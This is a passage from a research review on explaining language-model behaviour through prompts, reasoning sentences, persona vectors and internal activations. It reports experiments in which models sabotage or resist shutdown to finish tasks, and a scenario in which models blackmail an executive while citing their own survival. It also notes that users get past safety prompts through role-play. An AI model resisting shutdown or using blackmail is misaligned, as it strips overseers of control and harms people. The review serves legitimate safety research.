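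### Whether signal strength is the missing variable

Repairing a prompt by strengthening its task signal does not prove that a weak signal caused the failure. Adding a clear instruction would probably repair many of the same prompts, whatever had gone wrong. A stricter test would weaken the task signal in successful prompts to the level found in failed ones. If a weak signal caused the failures, the model should then make the same mistakes.

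The comparison may also exaggerate how much the heads' activity differs between right and wrong answers. Yang and colleagues selected heads that often decoded to task words on correctly answered prompts. Heads chosen that way will tend to look more active on those prompts than on others, partly by chance. Measuring the difference on prompts not used to choose the heads would avoid this.

People wrote the word lists by hand, which is another source of doubt. When three commercial language models wrote the lists instead, the resulting heads were comparable, so the particular words probably don't matter much. It is less certain that the words describe the task. "Cities" could be the category of the answer, in which case the same head might be just as active for "the largest city in Japan". In the test with even numbers, the supposed task heads decoded to "pair", "two" and "duo", which describe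 the list of two numbers at least as well as the rule for choosing between them.

A search based on words can also miss signals that matter. Todd and colleagues found that their English-to-French vector raised accuracy but decoded to nonsense. Nadaf found the same in six newer models, where vectors that gave over 90% accuracy decoded to incoherent lists of tokens. A failed prompt could therefore have strong lexical task heads but lack another task signal that doesn't translate into words.

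The failures that remained after patching could also have other explanations, such as missing knowledge. In the scoring model, suppose "Bluesmobile" gave "Dodge" a score of −5 because the model had barely learned who made the car. The producer signal would then have to exceed 10 to produce the right answer, and no realistic change of wording would fix the problem. The 17 main tasks are unusually easy to describe in one word, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether the mechanism extends to tasks that are harder to name.

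The largest gap is that the account does not explain what determines the signal's strength. More examples strengthen it and misleading examples weaken it, but these effects don't explain why one clear instruction should activate the heads more than another. Signal strength is an intermediate step between the wording and the answer. Someone could measure it inside the network to help predict an error, much as Huang and colleagues did with other high-level variables, but could not yet predict the signal's strength by reading the prompt.

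Signal strength is therefore a good candidate for one of the missing variables in these tasks. To show that it is the main one, researchers would have to hold it constant and find that accuracy no longer varied much between prompt wordings.

### How system prompts change a model's activations

A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's message to set a model's role, format or limits. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) used 100 general questions to measure how much 20 system prompts changed activations in 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

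Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the activations for a question with and without a system prompt:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

Each row of $X$ and $Y$ contains the activation for one token, after subtracting the average over all tokens. The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the tokens have the same pattern of similarities in both runs. Usama and Chang count a layer as changed if its average CKA is below 0.95.

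| Kind of system prompt | Example | Layers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a Shakespearean actor" | 50% |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points" | 45% |
| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT" | 26% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety" | 7% |
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant" | 5% |

These averages come from the 14 smaller models, but the three largest also changed far more under persona prompts than under safety prompts. Yet a simple classifier could identify the kind of system prompt from the activations at every layer of the smaller models, with an average accuracy of 98%. Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions without acting on them deeply, which they think explains why users can so often get around those instructions.

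The gap between registering an instruction and acting on it resembles the weak task signal behind the Bluesmobile error, but CKA does not measure how strong such a signal is. CKA subtracts the average activation, so if a system prompt added the same vector to every token's activation, CKA would still be 1. Todd and colleagues made GPT-J perform a new task by adding a single vector. A layer that changes little according to CKA could therefore contain an instruction with a large effect on behaviour.

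The safety prompts also had little relevance to the questions, which covered general subjects such as factual recall and creative writing. An instruction to refuse dangerous requests should hardly affect the response to a harmless one. The prompt "You have no restrictions" produced almost the same pattern of change across layers as the safety prompts, with an average correlation of 0.997. Usama and Chang take this to mean that both kinds of prompt use the same pathways. But the pattern shows only how much each layer changes, so two prompts could push the activations in opposite directions and still produce matching patterns.

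Their causal test is small and does not involve safety. They gave each model ten Python programming questions and replaced activations with those from a run without the system prompt, at the five layers that had changed most and, separately, at the five that had changed least. They then measured the change in the share of output lines that looked like code. A model passed if the effect of replacing the most-changed layers exceeded that of replacing the least-changed layers by more than 0.01. If each of the ten answers had 20 lines, that margin would be two lines in total.

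Sixteen of the 17 models passed, and the three largest had effects above 0.42, compared with less than 0.03. But replacing an activation with a nearly identical one can hardly change anything, so most models should pass almost automatically. The test shows that system prompts affect code through the layers they alter most. To support the claim about safety, the researchers would need to use harmful requests, replace the same layers, and count refusals.

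## Explaining behaviour by prompts, reasoning sentences and personas

An explanation of a model's behaviour can cite features of the prompt, sentences in the reasoning that the model writes before answering, or the character that the model is playing, without mentioning the model's components. Researchers can intervene on all three, so each can serve as a causal level.

### Rewording a prompt as an experiment

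In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue that rewording a prompt in a controlled way is a causal experiment like any other. A researcher changes one feature of the input, keeps the rest fixed and records what happens to the output. They call this prompt science and distinguish it from prompt engineering, where the aim is to find the wording that scores best, not to explain why it works.

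One of their examples uses shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A 2024 study by McCoy and colleagues found that a model handled shifts of 1, 3 and 13 but did far worse with others. The procedure is the same whatever the shift, but those three are common on the internet. How often a shift appears in training text therefore seems to affect how well the model does, much as the frequency of the answer did when GPT-4 counted letters.

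Holtzman and Tan also defend prompt sensitivity as a source of evidence. A model trained to predict text has to infer from small cues who is writing and why, so a comma that looks meaningless to a person may have been informative in training. This general account is plausible, but it doesn't yet explain any particular swing in accuracy. That would require predicting from the training text which way a given change to the prompt should move the answers.

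Rewording a prompt also tends to change several things at once. A clearer instruction may be longer, more emphatic or more specific than the original, so a researcher needs several versions and a control to find out which difference changed the behaviour.

### Ambiguous instructions about shutdown

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. One possible explanation is that the models value their own survival. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested another explanation, that the instructions did not make clear whether solving the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority.

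Gemini 2.5 Pro had to run a command repeatedly to get a series of problems, then submit all its answers. On the third run, a message warned that the next run would shut down the machine. Gemini counted as compliant only if its next action was to run the command again. The table shows the results, each from 1,000 attempts.

| When the shutdown comes | What the prompt specifies | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
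| During the problems | Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| During the problems | Allow the shutdown | 84% |
| During the problems | Shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| During the problems | The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| After Gemini submits its answers | Nothing about precedence | 100% |

Removing the conflict between the two goals ended the resistance, and so did ranking them. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions.

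The 93% in the first row counts all non-compliance, including saving work or reading a file, so it is not the rate at which Gemini sabotaged the shutdown. The third prompt ranked the goals and also told Gemini to keep running the command, because Gemini had sometimes accepted the shutdown by no longer issuing commands. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from that second instruction.

Google DeepMind tested the threat of replacement only with a prompt that already produced perfect compliance. A strong survival drive would probably have shown up anyway. A weak one would be easier to detect with the second prompt, where compliance could fall gradually. Google DeepMind accepts that a mild preference for survival remains possible.

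Other wordings worked less well. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

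*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports how often models resisted shutdown as the instruction to allow it in the user's message became firmer. Telling the models to comply reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the instruction specified that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, and 2% when it gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". For Grok 4, an explicit ranking seems to have mattered much more than the instruction to allow shutdown.

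### Resampling sentences in a model's reasoning

Google DeepMind also read the reasoning Gemini wrote before it acted. Whenever Gemini failed to comply with an instruction to allow the shutdown, it had mentioned needing to finish the problems or save its progress. That fits the explanation, but a sentence in a model's reasoning may have no influence on what the model does next.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure this influence by resampling.

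1. Take a piece of reasoning and choose one sentence, $S_i$.
2. Keep the text up to and including $S_i$, and have the model write the rest 100 times.
3. Remove $S_i$ too, and have the model continue from there 100 times. Call the new sentence in that position $T_i$.
4. Discard the runs in which $T_i$ means much the same as $S_i$.
5. Compare the final answers from the two sets of runs.

If $A$ is the final answer when the model keeps $S_i$, and $A'$ is the answer when it does not, then

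$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the right one appears in 80% of runs with the sentence and 30% without it. The sentence's importance is then 0.58.

This is close to a randomised experiment. The text so far determines the model's internal state, so chance alone decides which sentence comes next.

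Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to 20 solutions to hard maths problems by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had more influence on the answer than those that carried out calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer immediately, gave the opposite ranking. Both results make sense, because the forced answer changes when a number appears in the text, even though the model might have been almost certain to calculate that number once it had chosen its plan.

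One problem was to find how many binary digits are needed for the base-16 number 66666. The model began by multiplying five digits by four bits each, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three bits. The chance of reaching 19 fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumped at sentence 13, which introduced the plan to convert the number to decimal first. Forcing an immediate answer did not reveal this jump, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

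A second intervention stops all later tokens from attending to a chosen sentence and measures how the probabilities of each later sentence change. It is meant to isolate direct effects, whereas resampling also includes effects that pass through other sentences. The two methods agreed only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking attention puts the model in conditions unlike its training.

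### Stated motives and unstated hints

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used resampling to test whether reasoning sentences about self-preservation explain why models blackmail. Four reasoning models played an email assistant that learns of a plan to wipe it and of an affair that the executive in charge is having. In some responses, the models threatened to expose him after reasoning that included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

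A model can repeat an idea after a researcher removes it, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the text. Self-preservation sentences took only about one to four attempts to eliminate. Eliminating them changed the distribution of outcomes by a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of two to four percentage points if there were two equally likely outcomes. Sentences that formed a plan had more influence.

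The stated motive therefore did little to cause the blackmail. The result is weaker evidence about motives that the models never wrote down, and Macar and colleagues don't treat it as definitive evidence that self-preservation was absent.

They also found that inserting handwritten sentences discouraging blackmail into the reasoning had little effect on the outcome. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had generated in the same place had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. A researcher who tried only handwritten sentences might have concluded that the reasoning hardly mattered. Interchange interventions use values from real runs for a similar reason.

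Sometimes no single sentence in a model's reasoning is the right cause to cite for its answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and selected reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the first few sentences of that reasoning into a prompt with no hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint had slightly biased many choices in the reasoning, so by the standard of proportionality it is a better cause to cite than any sentence it influenced.

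Resampling takes a lot of computation because every sentence needs its own set of continuations. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) instead delete each sentence once and measure how much less probable the later sentences of the same text become. On one set of maths problems, their scores reflected the model's behaviour up to 15% to 30% better than the attention-blocking method did, depending on the model. But deletion explains only why one particular text continued as it did, while resampling estimates what the model would have done instead.

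### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find one from a short description of the trait. A program writes prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it, and the vector is the difference between the average activations on the two sets of responses. In the notation of Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*,

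$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

where $D^+$ contains responses that show the trait, $D^-$ contains responses that don't, and $h(x)$ is the average activation over the tokens of response $x$ at one layer.

The intervention, called steering, adds a multiple of $v$ to the residual stream while the model writes. Anthropic found that steering with the "sycophancy" vector produced flattery, and the "hallucination" vector produced invented facts. When system prompts encouraged or discouraged a trait to different degrees, activity along its vector before the response began also helped predict how strongly the response would show the trait.

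Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits in two open models. They called a trait steerable if it was weak at first and steering raised its score by at least 10 points out of 100. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, and in gpt-oss-20b, 18 were. Most of the others were "natural", meaning that the model already scored at least 70 and steering added little. But a high starting score leaves less room for an increase, and they only added the steering vectors. Subtracting the vectors would show whether they help to maintain those traits.

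Failing to find a vector doesn't prove that the model lacks one. The gpt-oss model refused to write "evil" examples, so there was nothing to average, but a vector from a fine-tuned version of the model worked when Zeng and colleagues transferred it.

Persona vectors are also not fully independent of one another. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model to be more nervous also made it more careless, with an effect 18% as large as the effect on nervousness. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) treats the vectors as summaries of a model's representations rather than complete accounts of the mechanism.

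### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a variable that covers whole characters. They had three open models play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and recorded up to 1,200 responses for each. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the model's ordinary helpful character minus the average for the roles. It lies close to the direction along which the roles differ most.

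Steering away from the Assistant end made the models more willing to adopt other identities. When prompted to act as a debugger, Qwen 3 32B normally gave its own name, but after steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years of experience. Steering towards the Assistant end reduced harmful responses to prompts that used role-play to get around safety training.

Constant steering can damage a model's other abilities, so Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which intervenes only when the model strays too far:

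$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{v}\,\min(\langle \mathbf{h}, \mathbf{v}\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $\langle \mathbf{h}, \mathbf{v}\rangle$ is the activation's position along the axis and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. If $\mathbf{v}$ has length one and $\tau$ is 5, an activation at 2 moves to 5, while one at 7 does not move.

Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Anthropic's summary of the work puts the reduction at roughly 50%. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold by comparing many settings on these same tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts.

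The axis also helps explain changes in character during a conversation. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, coding and writing tasks kept the models near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the next reply's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply. The position depends mostly on the latest message, so "drift" may be a slightly misleading name for these changes.

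Coding may be less protective over longer periods. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied long coding sessions with 23 frontier models and found that some models' personas changed substantially, mainly in how they described themselves and their tone.

Position on the axis only partly predicts harm. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a role for one turn and then made a harmful request. The model complied more often when the role was further from the Assistant, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variance. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon complied more often. Like total cholesterol, position on the axis can be the same for states with different effects.

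*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) suggests that prompts shift a model's internal persona and that this may explain why some prompts are brittle. This hypothesis is reasonable for prompts that change the mood or the apparent speaker. But the prompts in the experiments above were mostly written to change the model's character, so the experiments don't show that a persona shift explains the effect of a stray comma or a paraphrase.

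### Behavioural and internal evidence

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants researchers to interpret AI systems in terms of attitudes such as beliefs and desires, drawing on both the systems' mechanisms and their behaviour. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that methods for matching internal directions or circuits to these attitudes are too fragile. They would base interpretation mainly on demanding tests of behaviour in many realistic contexts and use internal methods as support.

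There is good evidence that mechanistic results are sensitive to the prompt. Circuits can change with a prompt's template, and function vectors for the same concept can differ greatly between open and multiple-choice questions. But behavioural results are sensitive to the prompt too. Someone who tested Grok 4 with only the weaker shutdown instructions would have formed a very different view of it from someone who used the strongest.

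Other critics accept internal methods but reject the search for neurons and circuits. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this search to forecasting the weather by tracing molecules. It cites a months-long study that found components for one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but these components worked less well when the format changed slightly. The essay argues that any explanation short enough for a person to grasp will leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. It favours top-down methods that read and change patterns across many neurons, as persona vectors do.

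The argument about rare cases also counts against top-down explanations, since a single direction for "sycophancy" is an even shorter summary than most circuits. The essay also goes too far in calling the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent", because Huang and colleagues used internal variables to predict errors on unfamiliar prompts. But those variables were directions that many neurons share, so the result supports the top-down approach more than it supports tracing circuits.

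The main objection to purely behavioural explanation is that different mechanisms can produce the same output on every input a researcher tries. Holtzman and Tan concede that internal methods are better at finding small differences in processing, such as the difference between the "clock" and the "pizza", two algorithms that networks can learn for the same kind of arithmetic. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that behavioural tests alone cannot assure safety, although it also finds serious problems with every kind of interpretability method.

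The shutdown experiments have the same limitation. A commenter on Google DeepMind's analysis argued that the models may well reason that a shutdown would stop them achieving their goal, but give more weight to explicit instructions. This account and the ambiguity account both predict every row of the table. They differ about situations that no instruction covers, where the commenter expects the same reasoning to produce other unwanted behaviour. Someone replied that instruction-following and a narrow aim of finishing the assigned task are enough to explain the results.

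Looking inside the model can settle such a disagreement, but so might a new prompt for which the two accounts predict different responses. Internal evidence becomes more valuable when nobody knows which prompt to try, or when the situation that would distinguish the accounts is too rare or dangerous to create.

Supporters of internal methods also disagree about how much detail they need. According to *The endgame for mechanistic interpretability*, Neel Nanda favours partial understanding that is useful on real models. Leo Gao defends the long-term search for circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, because he hopes deeper explanations will still hold when the model changes.

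### Where each level has worked better

Rewording the prompt has been the easiest way to control a model when the developer can say what it should do. Adding one priority to the prompt almost eliminated Grok 4's resistance to shutdown, and this did not require access to the model's weights. Prompts are also the only one of these levels at which outsiders can experiment on most commercial models.

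Persona directions are more useful when the prompt is the problem. If a user tells a model to play a criminal, that instruction competes with the developer's, but capping acts on the model's activations regardless of what either of them writes. Lu and colleagues compared capping only with no intervention, so a well-written system prompt might achieve some of the same benefit.

Resampling is better than reading the reasoning for finding out whether a stated reason affected a decision. In the blackmail case, reading the reasoning would have suggested the wrong cause. Resampling works less well as a monitor, because it needs many continuations and the influence may be spread over dozens of sentences.

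Internal variables have been better predictors of which answers will be wrong, as Huang and colleagues found with prices in an unfamiliar currency. Intervening on the model's internals also distinguished between algorithms with identical outputs, as in the questions about months. Strengthening the lexical task heads corrected some wrong answers caused by an unclear task, but a user who can see that the prompt is ambiguous would do better to rewrite it.
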